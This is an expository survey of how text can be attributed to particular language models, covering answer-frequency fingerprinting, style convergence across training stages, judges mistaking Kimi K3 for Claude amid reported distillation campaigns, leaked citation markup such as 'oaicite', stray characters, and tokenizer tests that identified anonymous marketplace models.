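Parikh (2026), in *Forty Questions*, used the census to identify individual models. The method keeps a count of each model's past answers and scores every candidate on a new set:

score = the sum, over all the new answers, of log((n + 0.1) / (N + 0.1V))

This time n is how often the candidate gave that answer before, N is the number of its past answers to the question, and V is approximately the number of different answers that all the models gave. The method picks the candidate with the highest score. If a new answer is "gouda", Fable 5 has n = 8. A model that never named gouda in eight tries has n = 0, so the answer favours Fable 5 by 8.1 to 0.1, a likelihood ratio of 81. The size of this ratio is unreliable because eight tries are too few to measure how rarely a model names gouda. Replacing 0.1 with 0.01 would raise the ratio to 801 without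 changing the method's accuracy.

With 94 candidates, guessing would be right 1.1% of the time. The method did far better, even with one answer per question:

| Questions | Right model | Right family |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.1% | 39.9% |
| 10 | 54.5% | 63.6% |
| 20 | 78.2% | 84.9% |
| 40 | 92.5% | 96.0% |
| 96 | 98.4% | 100% |

These figures are not directly comparable with Bruckner's 59.5%. Parikh's method uses earlier answers from the model being identified, whereas Bruckner's family test uses only answers from other models in the same family. The scoring method also affects accuracy. When Parikh applied Jensen–Shannon distance to one answer for each of forty questions, accuracy was only 65%, because a single answer is too few to estimate a spread.

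The habits were fairly stable. Fourteen models, retested between a few weeks and three months later, kept the same favourite answer on 89% of questions. Hidden instructions make models somewhat harder to identify. Telling a model that it was "Ava, a friendly assistant" lowered accuracy by 9 to 16 points.

Parikh also checked 96 connections to 13 open models through the marketplace OpenRouter, and 92 matched the advertised model. One connection sold as Meta's Llama 4 Maverick instead matched Google's Gemma 4, and Maverick ranked 91st of the 94 candidates. When prompted for its name, the model output "Gemma 4" in two of three tries. The bills provided independent evidence, since three test messages were billed as 20, 43 and 24 input tokens. Gemma's tokenizer produces exactly those counts, whereas Maverick's produces 15, 40 and 21. The provider replied that it was serving Maverick but did not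 explain the token counts.

Another connection, sold as Kimi K2.5, matched the older Kimi K2. But other providers' copies of K2.5 also matched K2 once Parikh turned off their reasoning, the steps some models work through before answering. A mismatch may therefore come from a different setting rather than a different model.

A single longer answer can replace the forty questions. Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *One Sequence Is Enough*, asked each of 51 models to choose 294 whole numbers between 1 and 355 by instinct. Their classifier, which uses which numbers occur and how each follows from those before it, identified the model from one list 92.7% of the time. With only the first 32 numbers, accuracy was 50.3%. Of the 55 errors on full lists, 37 confused models from the same family. With four lists per model, accuracy rose to 97.1%, and every remaining error was within a family.

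Both methods are closed-set. Like Bruckner's, they also need access to the suspected model, so neither can attribute an existing text.

### Whether newer models are more alike

If models keep converging on the same answers, each answer will reveal less about its source. Census scores fell with newer releases in four of the six major lineages. The last column below gives the correlation between release order and surprisal among models of a similar tier (small, fast models or flagships). A correlation of −1 would mean every release was more conventional than the one before.

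| Lineage | Earlier release (bits) | Later release (bits) | Correlation within a tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | GPT-3.5 Turbo (2.06) | GPT-6.1 Sol (1.24) | −0.47 |
| Gemini | 2.5 Pro (2.11) | 3.6 Flash (1.13) | −0.89, Flash models |
| Grok | 4.20 (1.82) | 4.5 (1.17) | −0.60 |
| Qwen | 2.5 72B (1.98) | 3.7 Plus (1.30) | −0.70, flagships |
| Claude | Opus 4.5 (1.00) | Sonnet 5.5 (1.98) | +0.40, flagships |

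Claude's score fell at first, like the others', from 2.29 for Claude 3 Haiku to the lowest in the census. The decline partly reversed in the fifth generation, where Opus 5 scores 1.67 and Fable 5 scores 1.76, but Sonnet 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 all score between 1.19 and 1.35. DeepSeek, the sixth lineage, shows no steady trend. Its score doubled from 1.61 to 3.23 between two releases built on the same base model, then fell to about 1.8 in the next generation.

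The tiers matter because a lineage may begin with a large model and end with a small one, as Gemini's does in the table. When Parikh compared models of the same tier, the correlation across all six lineages shrank to −0.12, which could easily be chance. Leaving out Claude brings it back to −0.40, but Parikh made that choice after seeing the data. The evidence supports a decline in four lineages but doesn't establish that newer models are more alike in general.

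Some questions remain useful even in the lineages that converge. In categories with a dominant answer, the newest models from the major labs average 0.48 bits, compared with 1.04 for the oldest. In categories where no answer exceeds 40%, the newest average 2.51 bits and the oldest 2.90.

### Where in training the sameness arises

Some labs publish a copy of a model after each stage of training, so researchers can look for the stage at which the answers converge. Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example conversations. Training on preferences between answers often follows, and then reinforcement learning, which rewards good results.

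Parikh ran the census on the stages of OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model. Surprisal was 5.88 bits for the base model, 2.44 after fine-tuning and 2.15 at the end, so nearly all of the fall came with fine-tuning. Part of that fall came from the model learning to answer questions, since a base model only continues text. Parikh therefore also looked at the base model's probabilities for the half-dozen or so most popular answers in each category. The base model already ranked the other models' favourite first in 68% of categories, against 17% by chance. Fine-tuning did not raise that share, but it did concentrate more probability on the favourite.

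Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, tested this explanation by controlling the examples. They fine-tuned a Llama base model on about 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none of them about the topics they would test. The model still developed favourite metaphors for most of those topics. Adding one example of a favourite made it far more common, up to 92% of answers on one topic. Adding "Time is a sandwich" once had no such effect, and the model kept comparing time to a river. The sandwich metaphor took five to seven copies to become established.

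Base models can show the same favourites without any fine-tuning. When the prompt began "Sure! Happy to help", the Llama base model compared time to a river in 87% of its metaphors, while the base versions of OLMo 3 and Qwen3 usually compared it to a thief. Pretraining can therefore produce differences between models as well as similarities.

Models behave in much the same way when asked for a random number. Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026), in *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, gave two model families 100 openings, from "drum roll" to "According to my calculations". The base models' choices varied greatly with the opening. After fine-tuning, the choices hardly varied and closely matched those that one of the openings had produced in the base model. A pattern found in one family's base model could also predict the other family's choices after fine-tuning, which would help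 explain why unrelated models share habits. These results somewhat overstate the match, however, because the researchers picked the closest of 100 patterns after seeing the result.

"Serendipity" fits this account less well. The OLMo base model never chose it in 199 attempts, but after fine-tuning it was the top answer, at 14%. The word appears in only 395 of the 2.15 million fine-tuning examples. Some of them show an imitation random-word tool, which returns "serendipity" more often than any other word. Those examples are a plausible source, but Parikh has not tested this by retraining the model without them.

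The stage at which variety disappears also depends on the training data. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared two versions of OLMo 3 on 15 tasks with longer answers. The version that learned from the reasoning of two other models lost 62% of the base model's variety of meaning during fine-tuning and another 4% in preference training. The version with more varied examples lost 38% and then another 23% in the same two stages. Both ended with little more than a third of the original variety. A third group of models, which went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, kept 93%.

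## Kimi K3 taken for Claude

Language models can also judge which model wrote a text, but even the best of these judges sometimes agree on the wrong company. Desai and colleagues asked leading models to name the source of a text without giving them a list of candidates. The texts included 75 by Kimi K3, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, split equally among stories, news articles and opinion pieces. Claude Fable 5.2, the most accurate judge, attributed none of them to Moonshot. Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon each attributed at least 89% of K3's texts to Claude. They did the same with texts by GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu.

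Fable 5.2 recognized Moonshot's earlier models. It named Moonshot for 70 of the 75 texts by Kimi K2.5 and 58 of the 75 by K2.6, the two releases before K3. Its recognition of Alibaba's Qwen models also fell sharply with the newest ones, which it mistook for OpenAI's GPT. The percentages below show the share of texts for which Fable 5.2 named the right lab.

| Lab | Earlier releases | Latest releases | Usual answer for the latest |
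|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.5 (93%), K2.6 (77%) | Kimi K3 (0%) | Claude |
| Zhipu | GLM-4.7 (26%), GLM-5.1 (11%) | GLM-5.3 (0%) | Claude |
| Alibaba | Qwen3 235B (80%), Qwen3.6 27B (89%) | Qwen3.8 27B (1%), Qwen3.8 Max (0%) | GPT |
| MiniMax | M2.5 (7%) | M3 (0%), M3.1 Flash (0%) | GPT |
| xAI | None tested | Grok 4.7 (5%) | GPT |

These errors make a verdict of "Claude" much less informative. Fable 5.2 named Anthropic for 99.3% of the texts that Claude models wrote and for at least 89% of K3's, so the verdict barely helps distinguish Claude from K3 (the likelihood ratio is at most about 1.1). Across the whole collection, Fable 5.2 was right 50.6% of the time when it named Anthropic and 38.7% when it named OpenAI. Both percentages would be higher in a sample with a larger share of Claude and GPT texts, because those two labs made only eight of the 34 models in this one.

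### An unfamiliar model or a changed style

A judge that does not know a model may attribute its text to a famous lab whose models write in a roughly similar way. The dates support this explanation, since Fable 5.2's training data ends in June 2026 and K3, GLM-5.3, Grok 4.7 and both Qwen3.8 models came out after that.

But Fable 5.2 identified the right lab for every text by GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, which came out in September and October and are from the largest labs. A judge can evidently identify the lab behind a model it has never seen if the model still writes like its predecessors, but K3 apparently does not write like K2.5 and K2.6.

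The other explanation is that K3 picked up Claude's style, perhaps because Moonshot trained it on Claude's outputs (distillation). K3 could both resemble Claude and be unfamiliar to the judges. The accuracy figures cannot show how much each contributes, so Desai and colleagues examined the judges' reasons and then the texts.

### The traits the judges cited

Each judge had to list the features behind its answer and quote examples. Opus 5.5 then sorted these observations into several hundred recurring cues, without seeing which judge made each one or which lab it pointed to. Desai and colleagues counted a cue as one of Claude's traits if it appeared at least twice as often in observations pointing to Claude as in those pointing to other labs. A judge that names Claude only because it is well known should cite few of these traits.

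They found this for most of the open-model texts that the judges attributed to Claude, except those by K3 and GLM-5.3. All three judges noted the same dry wit in the K3 and GLM-5.3 texts as in Claude's. Opus 5.5 also noted endings that return to the opening and articles that close on a quotation, while Argon noted spaced dashes and asides in parentheses. The judges found these features far less often in earlier Kimi and GLM models.

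Deciding that a text was Claude's was not enough to make the judges list Claude's traits. Opus 5.5 and Argon attributed 88% and 93% of the texts by an older model, Kimi K2, to Claude, nearly the same shares as for K3, but they cited far more of Claude's traits in K3's texts. This comparison tests the objection, familiar from Morelli's Giorgiones, that a judge that has already settled on Claude may look for Claude's traits.

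Two of the three judges, Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, are Claude models, but Google's Argon agreed with them about K3. The Claude judges also don't seem to see their own style everywhere, since they cited several of GPT's traits and hardly any of Claude's for Grok 4.7, Qwen3.8 Max and the two newest MiniMax models.

### Counting common words

The stronger check does not depend on a judge's description. Desai and colleagues used Burrows's Delta, the stylometric measure that Rudnicka applied to texts about diabetes. They counted the 150 most common words and 16 other features, such as dashes, semicolons, sentence length and one-sentence paragraphs. For each feature they calculated how many standard deviations a model's average lay above or below the average for all texts of that kind. The distance between two models is:

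distance = the average, over all 166 features, of the absolute difference between the two models' values

If K3's rate of using "and" is 0.5 standard deviations above average and a Claude model's is 0.7, for example, that word contributes a difference of 0.2. Chance variation keeps the measured distance above 0 even between models with identical habits. To estimate the effect of chance, Desai and colleagues split each model's texts into random halves and found that the halves were about 0.2 apart.

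K3 and GLM-5.3 were closest to a Claude model, while Qwen3.8 Max and the newest MiniMax models were closest to a GPT model. These distances were between 0.21 and 0.24, whereas earlier releases from the same labs were at least 0.27 from their nearest neighbours. The latest models are therefore almost as close to a rival's model as half of a model's own texts are to the other half. This comparison slightly exaggerates the resemblance, because the halves contain fewer texts than the full samples and so vary more by chance.

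The word counts also predicted the judges' mistakes. Among models from outside the three largest labs, the judges tended to mistake a model for Claude more often the closer its word counts were to Claude's relative to GPT's, with a rank correlation of 0.85 (1 would be a perfect match in order). For example, MiniMax's M2.5 had word counts closest to those of Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the judges mostly answered Claude. In news and opinion pieces, the next model, M3, was closest to GPT-5.6 Sol, and the judges nearly always answered GPT. This change between releases shows that the judges were not always falling back on the same famous name.

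K3 might also resemble Claude only because both are recent, since recent models from several labs share a dense style. To test this, Desai and colleagues measured density in six ways, including how often a text stacks three or more nouns together and how far apart grammatically linked words are. They used regression to predict each of the 166 features from these six measures, subtracted the prediction, and recalculated the distances from what was left. For example, if dense writing tends to use "of" less often, only a shortage of "of" beyond the expected amount still counts.

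K3 and GLM-5.3 remained closest to a Claude model in all three kinds of text, and the newest Qwen and MiniMax models remained closest to a GPT model. K3's shift toward Claude shrank to 48% of its original size and GLM-5.3's to 71%, while the shifts toward GPT kept their full size. A general change in how new models write could therefore explain about half of K3's shift toward Claude, but the rest is harder to explain this way.

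### How training passes on a manner

Distillation can transfer style even when nobody wants it to. In the simplest form of distillation, a lab collects a teacher model's answers and trains a student model to predict them token by token. The training penalises the student for giving a low probability to the teacher's next token, whether that token helps solve the problem or only reflects the teacher's style.

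Suppose a teacher puts a spaced dash at a certain kind of pause 60% of the time, and the student gives that dash a probability of q. The student's average penalty at such a pause is:

penalty = −(0.6 × log q + 0.4 × log(1 − q))

The penalty is smallest when q is 0.6, the teacher's rate. With enough examples, training pushes the student toward the teacher's rate for this habit and for thousands of others, including how often it writes "the".

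Sun and colleagues trained two different base models on the same ChatGPT dialogues. A classifier's accuracy in telling the two models apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, where guessing gives 50%. They also trained two copies of one base model, each on the outputs of a different model, and a classifier could tell the copies apart 98.9% of the time. In these experiments, a model's style depended much more on which model's answers it was trained on than on its base model.

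The teacher–student pairs tested by Modarres and colleagues seem to contradict this at first. They trained a classifier to distinguish each student from the model that had taught it:

| Teacher | Student | Accuracy, all features | Accuracy when the prompt's shared content is removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 Minitron 4B | 74.6% | 80.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | Gemma 2 2B | 77.9% | 88.5% |
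| Mistral NeMo 12B | Mistral NeMo Minitron 8B | 99.6% | 99.9% |

Distillation does not guarantee that a student will write like its teacher. The Llama student was easier to tell from its teacher than any of the six pairs of Llama siblings were from each other. For Mistral, either layout or word choice alone separated student from teacher about 99% of the time. Each student is smaller than its teacher, and differences in later training may have added to the gap.

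The two results concern different questions, though. Modarres and colleagues tested whether a classifier given hundreds of answers from both models could find any consistent difference that remained. They did not test whether the student was still more like its teacher than like other models. A student can differ from its teacher in small, consistent ways and still resemble it more than any other model. So a classifier trained on K3 and Claude might well separate them, while a judge that has never seen K3 takes its texts for Claude's.

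How much of a teacher model's style a student picks up probably depends on what material it learns from and how it is trained afterward. Sun and colleagues used general dialogues, which contain plenty of ordinary prose. A lab that collected only code might transfer less of the teacher's style, and further training on the lab's own examples could hide some of what did transfer. Modarres and colleagues found that training on mathematics problems slightly changed how models wrote about other subjects, so narrow material can have wider effects. They did not measure whether the models' writing became more like the training examples.

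### The accusations of distillation

Public accusations against Moonshot began before K3 existed. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000.

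Anthropic traced the accounts in that post through IP addresses, request metadata, shared infrastructure and, in some cases, information from industry partners. None of the evidence in the post concerns how the companies' models write. Data from the Moonshot accounts matched the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic caught the MiniMax campaign while it was still running, and when a new Claude model came out, nearly half of MiniMax's traffic moved to it within 24 hours.

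Records of this kind are much better evidence than style of who collected a model's outputs. But outsiders have to take the records largely on trust, because the post describes them without publishing them. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses, and it uses the accusations to argue for restrictions on chip exports to China.

According to Desai and colleagues, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Moonshot had run another campaign against Claude from May to July, the month K3 was released. Anthropic also reported that Zhipu had run a 17-day campaign against Claude Opus 4.8 in June and July, before releasing GLM-5.3 in August.

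That September, the US government's NSA, FBI and cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory that also accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (another name for Zhipu) of running distillation campaigns. CyberScoop quotes the agencies as writing that these campaigns "form the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports that the agencies accept distillation as a legitimate technique but object to misusing accounts, using proxies to hide who was asking, and trying to get around providers' controls.

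The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* adds that the agencies accuse Moonshot of having collected millions of Claude and GPT exchanges since mid-2025 to use in its Kimi models. They also accuse Z.AI of taking output from Claude Opus and GPT-5.5 that amounted to billions of tokens. Desai and colleagues report that the advisory makes a still more direct claim, that Moonshot trained K3 on data from Claude Fable 5. Traffic records could show that Moonshot collected such data, but proving that K3 was trained on it would take further evidence, such as training files or testimony from someone who worked on the model.

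Just Security reports that OpenAI separately told the US House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions to harvest outputs.

Elon Musk, the head of xAI, testified in the 2026 case *Musk v. Altman* that the company had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models, as Desai and colleagues report. His admission is stronger evidence than a competitor's claim, because he had little reason to invent it. The word "partly" leaves open how much of any particular Grok model came from OpenAI.

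Before K3 came out, the Chinese embassy in Washington denied earlier accusations. TechRadar quotes its statement that Beijing "attaches great importance to the protection of intellectual property rights". The embassy represents the Chinese government rather than Moonshot or Zhipu, and its statement does not address what data the companies used.

### How well the accusations fit the errors

Desai and colleagues call the judges' errors consistent with the reports of distillation. They are, but the reports are broad enough to fit several other patterns too:

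| Model | Reported source of the outputs | Lab or model the judges usually name |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | Claude |
| GLM-5.3 | Several leading models, including Claude and GPT | Claude |
| Qwen3.8 Max | Claude and GPT-5, for Alibaba's models generally | GPT |
| MiniMax M3 | Claude and GPT-5, for MiniMax's models generally | GPT |
| Grok 4.7 | OpenAI's models, for xAI generally | GPT |
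| Qwen3.6 27B | Claude | Alibaba (Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, but not Argon) |

The reports would have fitted equally well if the judges had taken GLM-5.3 for GPT and MiniMax M3 for Claude. The match is most informative for K3, because the advisory names one source model and the judges name that model's family.

Anthropic reports that Alibaba distilled Claude into Qwen3.5 through Qwen3.7, using more exchanges than any other lab. Yet Fable 5.2 correctly attributed 89% of Qwen3.6's texts to Alibaba, and Opus 5.5 did so for 68%. Similarly, Fable 5.2 recognised most of the texts by Moonshot's K2.6, which came out in April, after the February accusation against Moonshot. If these accusations are right, a lab can train on Claude's outputs without making its model write noticeably like Claude. One possible reason is that the campaigns Anthropic described in February concentrated on reasoning, coding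 and tool use, while the judges read stories, news and opinion. A model's lack of resemblance to Claude is therefore poor evidence that its makers did not use Claude's outputs.

### What style alone could prove

A close resemblance to Claude does not show how the resemblance arose. Moonshot could have collected Claude's answers through fraudulent accounts, bought a dataset that contained them, or trained on the output of another model that had already learned from Claude. It could also have picked up Claude's writing from the open web. Desai and colleagues cite an estimate that 31.1% of the tokens in quality-filtered web text from August 2026 came from AI, so a lab that gathers public text now collects a lot of other models' writing even if it doesn't intend to.

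Similar training might also produce similar mannerisms without any copying. Labs hire raters to judge answers, and raters at two companies may like the same dry wit and quiet endings. The shared dense style shows that models from different labs can come to write alike.

Neither explanation easily accounts for the details. OpenAI and Google also train on text from the web, yet Fable 5.2 never mistook any of their models' texts for Claude's. In the word counts, every Claude, GPT and Gemini model was closest to another model from its own lab. Convergence has evidently not erased the differences between the largest labs. K3 also came out less than three months after K2.6, which is a short time for gradual changes in public text to turn a recognisable Kimi into a model that three judges take for Claude. A new post-training recipe could change a model's style that quickly, but that alone would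 not explain why the style moved toward one particular competitor's.

To turn this into a likelihood ratio, an investigator would need to know how often a model writes like Claude when its makers have used Claude's outputs, and how often it does when they have not. Nobody has measured the second rate for current models. Measuring it would require models with fully documented training data, including some from labs that deliberately filtered out AI writing. Until then, the style evidence favours distillation over coincidence for K3 by an unknown amount.

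Stylistic evidence is more useful when combined with access records. Anthropic's records concern who collected Claude's outputs, but they cannot show what Moonshot did with them. K3's style helps fill that gap because it suggests that text like Claude's shaped the model, though it cannot show where Moonshot got that text or whether the company broke any rules to get it.

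## Leftover markup, stray characters and an unnamed model

Some tells have little to do with how a model writes. The software around a chatbot may fail to hide internal code, or a fault in training may make a model insert a foreign character into a file name. These slips are rare, but a single one can point to a particular company or even a particular release.

### The "oaicite" markers in a White House report

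In May 2025 a US government commission under Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. published the "Make America Healthy Again" (MAHA) report on chronic disease in children. A week later, NOTUS's *The MAHA Report Cites Studies That Don't Exist* reported that some of the research it cited did not exist. The same day, Weber and Gilbert of The Washington Post reported that some of the reference links contained the string "oaicite". Their story also ran in the Daily Herald as *White House MAHA Report may have garbled science by using AI*. They counted 522 footnotes, at least 37 of which appeared more than once. Nearly half of the footnotes had links, at least 21 of which were dead.

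When ChatGPT cites a source, it writes this marker, a short code, where the citation belongs. The program that displays the answer normally replaces the code with a link, but if that fails, the user sees the code. *How fake citations appeared in RFK Jr.’s MAHA report* (Tuquero, 2025) dates a thread about the code on OpenAI's forum, *Why is ChatGPT adding content references?*, to December 2024. One user there found the code at the end of a script, and others found it in structured data or when using web search.

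In another thread, *Citation markers are added as code, in code examples*, a user found a marker inside a database query and asked ChatGPT what it was. ChatGPT replied that it was an internal citation marker that the software usually replaces. A chatbot's explanation of its own software may be a guess, but this one fits the users' examples.

The model can also cause the fault. Some of the codes must end with a particular special character. In *Unexpected reference tokens appearing in assistant output*, a developer complained that customers could see citation codes, and a reply pointed out that the model had written the wrong closing character. The developer had just tried the newly released GPT-5.4 and thought it made the mistake more often.

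The "oai" in "oaicite" presumably stands for OpenAI. A human writer has little reason to type "oaicite", and other companies' chatbots use different codes, so the marker is very strong evidence that the text came from OpenAI's software. It is much less useful for identifying the model, because OpenAI can replace the model behind ChatGPT and keep the same citation code. Other companies also build chatbots on OpenAI's models.

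The marker also doesn't show who wrote the report. Someone may have written a passage and then asked ChatGPT for sources to support it, or ChatGPT may have written the passage too. Weber and Gilbert called the marker a definitive sign that someone had used AI to collect the research, which is about as much as it can prove. The nonexistent studies suggest that the use of AI went beyond the marked links, but they don't help identify which chatbot was used, because many chatbots invent references.

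Karoline Leavitt, the White House press secretary, blamed "formatting issues" and referred a question about AI to the health department, which did not reply to Tuquero. Officials also refused to say who had written the report, according to The Week's *White House tackles fake citations in MAHA report*.

### Traces of other chatbots

Volunteer editors on Wikipedia keep a guide to recognising text that people have pasted from chatbots. Wikipedia's *Signs of AI writing* calls leaked citation code "an unambiguous indicator" and notes that every chatbot has a different pattern. The October 2026 version and an earlier copy of Wikipedia's guide list these examples:

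| Product | What appears in the text | Explanation or first sighting |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | "oaicite", "contentReference" or "oai_citation" | A bug puts code in place of a link |
| ChatGPT | "turn0search0", with the last number rising through the text | Pasting turns a link into placeholder code; first seen in February 2025 |
| ChatGPT | "attributableIndex" with a pair of numbers | Code at the end of a sentence |
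| Perplexity, probably | "attached_file" or "web" with a number | Seen since autumn 2025 |
| Grok | A "grok-card" tag | Code after a citation |
| Gemini | Highlighting on some or all of the text | Apparently left over from a feature for double-checking answers |

Links can also reveal a chatbot, because ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot sometimes add a tag with the product's name to the address of a page they cite. Grok uses a similar tag. According to the guide, ChatGPT's tag is near-definitive proof that ChatGPT was involved, but not that it wrote the text, because some editors use AI only to find citations for existing passages. On Wikipedia, anyone can check the article's edit history to see whether the passage was there before the citation. Readers of the MAHA report had no such record of its drafting.

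Other traces of markup are less specific. Most chatbots format their answers in Markdown, which uses asterisks for bold type and hash signs for headings. Wikipedia uses different symbols, so Markdown in a Wikipedia article suggests that someone pasted the text from a chatbot. But many programmers and note-takers also use Markdown, and it hardly helps to identify which chatbot wrote the text.

Curly quotation marks are even weaker evidence. According to the guide, ChatGPT and DeepSeek typically use them, while Gemini and Claude typically don't. But Microsoft Word and Apple's devices automatically turn straight marks into curly ones, so the marks in an essay may come from the student's word processor.

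### Unusual spaces from o3 and o4-mini

In April 2025, Rumi Technologies reported that two new OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, were putting narrow no-break spaces in longer answers such as essays. This character looks much like an ordinary space but keeps the words on either side of it on the same line. Rumi thought the spaces might be a watermark. According to Aragon Research's *Unseen Marks*, OpenAI replied that they were unintentional, "a quirk of large-scale reinforcement learning".

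Aragon Research was not entirely convinced, because the spaces appeared in a systematic pattern, but a learned habit would also be systematic. In *New ChatGPT Models Seem to Leave Watermarks on Text*, a discussion on the forum Hacker News, one reader observed that the spaces in Rumi's examples were where a careful typesetter might put them, such as between "FY" and "2025" or between "$8.7" and "billion". A model could have learned this from well-typeset documents, and reinforcement learning would not have discouraged it if the scoring treated both kinds of space alike. The spaces would also make a poor watermark, since anyone could remove them with one search and replace.

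OpenAI's explanation is therefore plausible, and if it is right, the spaces are a tell. Their value as evidence depends on the document. French typesetters put narrow no-break spaces before some punctuation marks, and a professionally designed report may contain them for good reason. They are harder to explain in an essay that a student supposedly typed in an ordinary word processor.

A user on OpenAI's forum reported the same spaces in answers from GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, and had started telling the model in prompts not to use them. Others in the thread suspected that the characters had got into the training data by mistake. The spaces thus continued for at least four months, and they are better evidence of an OpenAI model than of o3 in particular.

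### DeepSeek V3.1's stray character

Goldman (2025), in *China's DeepSeek quietly releases an open-source rival to GPT-5*, reported the release of DeepSeek V3.1 on 21 August 2025. Users soon noticed that the model sometimes inserted the Chinese character 极, meaning "extreme", where it made no sense. Efficient Ops' *Why DeepSeek V3.1 Randomly Inserts the Chinese Character "极"* describes how the character, simplified or traditional, could stop a program from compiling or make structured data invalid. A user of the coding program Cursor complained in a forum report, *Deepseek3.1 bugs*, that 极 often appeared in file paths when the model edited existing code.

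The proposed causes are guesses. Some users noticed that in the tokenizer, which gives every token a number, 极 was next to another token that might have been involved. This alone explains little, because a language model learns a separate set of values for each token. Adjacent numbers, such as 500 and 501, are no particular reason to expect a model to confuse two tokens.

Efficient Ops gives two other theories, that the training data contained the stray character or that the model had learned to use it as a shortcut. BestHub's *Why GPT‑5 Models Keep Talking About Goblins*, which is mainly about a different quirk, combines them. It suggests that poorly cleaned data taught the model to use 极 to mark the end of a passage or a change of language. This would explain why the character appeared in unrelated kinds of text, but the article dates the bug to 2023, two years before V3.1 existed.

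DeepSeek addressed the problem with an update, V3.1-Terminus. TechNode's *DeepSeek releases V3.1 Terminus model with improved stability* (2025) reported on 23 September that the update reduced mixed Chinese and English output and "rare character errors", but gave no cause. DataFunTalk's *DeepSeek‑V3.1‑Terminus Fixes the ‘Extreme’ Bug and Outperforms Gemini 2.5 Pro* identifies these errors as the 极 bug. The Cursor user also wrote that Terminus fixed the bug.

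DeepSeek's newest model therefore had the fault for about a month. The character can still appear in later texts, because anyone who downloaded V3.1, an open model, can keep using it. A 极 in the middle of an English file path is unusually specific evidence, since it points to one release rather than to DeepSeek in general. A Chinese character between two English words is weaker evidence, because other bilingual models can mix languages too.

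### Hunter Alpha

On 11 March 2026 a free model called Hunter Alpha appeared on the marketplace OpenRouter without its developer's name. Labs sometimes test new models there anonymously, so that their reputation doesn't influence users' feedback. Many developers suspected that this one was V4, the model DeepSeek was about to release. Baptista (2026), in *A mystery AI model has developers buzzing*, reported the clues for Reuters a week later:

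| Clue | Why it suggested DeepSeek | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One trillion parameters, and room for a million tokens of text at once | Chinese media expected V4 to have similar specifications | The comparison was with rumours, and other labs could build a model of that size |
| Training data up to May 2025 | DeepSeek's own chatbot gave the same date | Different labs' data can end in the same month |
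| Answers calling it a Chinese model trained mainly in Chinese | DeepSeek is a Chinese company | So are many of its competitors |
| The timing | V4 might come out as early as April | Other companies were also preparing releases |
| The way it reasoned | It resembled DeepSeek's models | Similar training can produce similar reasoning |

Daniel Dewhurst, an AI engineer, thought the reasoning was probably the strongest clue, because its style is "hard to disguise" and reflects how a model was trained. Even if he is right, models from two labs can share a style, as Kimi K3 and Claude do. The clues also pointed to DeepSeek partly because it was the best-known Chinese lab with a large model on the way. Since they shared that reason, they were weaker together than their number suggested.

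Umur Ozkul, who runs independent tests of AI models, disagreed and concluded that Hunter Alpha was probably not V4, because its architecture and the way it handled tokens differed from DeepSeek's existing systems. He was right. On 18 March Xiaomi, a Chinese maker of phones and electric cars, announced that Hunter Alpha was an early test version of its own model, MiMo-V2-Pro. *Mystery AI model suspected to be DeepSeek V4* (Baptista, 2026) adds that the head of Xiaomi's model team, Luo Fuli, used to be a researcher at DeepSeek. This may help explain why the two companies' models reasoned alike, though that is only a guess.

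Ozkul's evidence counted against DeepSeek but did not point to Xiaomi, which Baptista's first story does not mention. Similarly, ruling out two possible painters of the *Portrait of a Lady* did not lead Morelli to Licinio. Ozkul's conclusion could also have been wrong, because DeepSeek might have changed its tokenizer for V4.

### How a tokenizer identifies a family

A month before Hunter Alpha, another anonymous model on OpenRouter showed how to use a tokenizer as evidence. In February 2026, davedean (2026), in *Identifying Pony Alpha*, sent the model short test strings. Services that charge by the token report how many tokens each message contains, so the tester can run the same strings through known tokenizers and compare the counts. Three of the strings gave these results:

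| Test string | Pony Alpha | Qwen2.5 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Hello, world!" | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| The start of a short computer program | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| Emoji of a llama, a horse and a unicorn | 7 | 3 | 8 |

The greeting doesn't help identify the model because every tokenizer gives the same count. The program rules out DeepSeek-V3's tokenizer, and the emoji rule out Qwen2.5's. The tokenizers of Llama 3 and Zhipu's GLM-4 both matched Pony Alpha on the first two strings, so those strings alone could not separate them. Emoji are useful because different tokenizers split them into different numbers of pieces.

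Unlike a model's word choices, these counts are not random. A tokenizer always splits the same string the same way, so one genuine mismatch rules it out. A single match may be a coincidence, but several are good evidence. If two unrelated tokenizers gave equal counts for half of all test strings, and the strings were independent, they would agree on ten in a row only about once in a thousand tries.

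The tester has to allow for any tokens the service adds to each message and trust the reported count. Parikh used the same kind of evidence when the token counts billed for a connection sold as Llama 4 Maverick matched Gemma's tokenizer.

As davedean notes, labs tend to have their own tokenizer and keep it for a long time. The counts can therefore identify a model family, but they could not have shown whether Pony Alpha was a GLM-4.8 or a GLM-5. Five days after Pony Alpha appeared, Zhipu confirmed that the model was part of its GLM-5 system.

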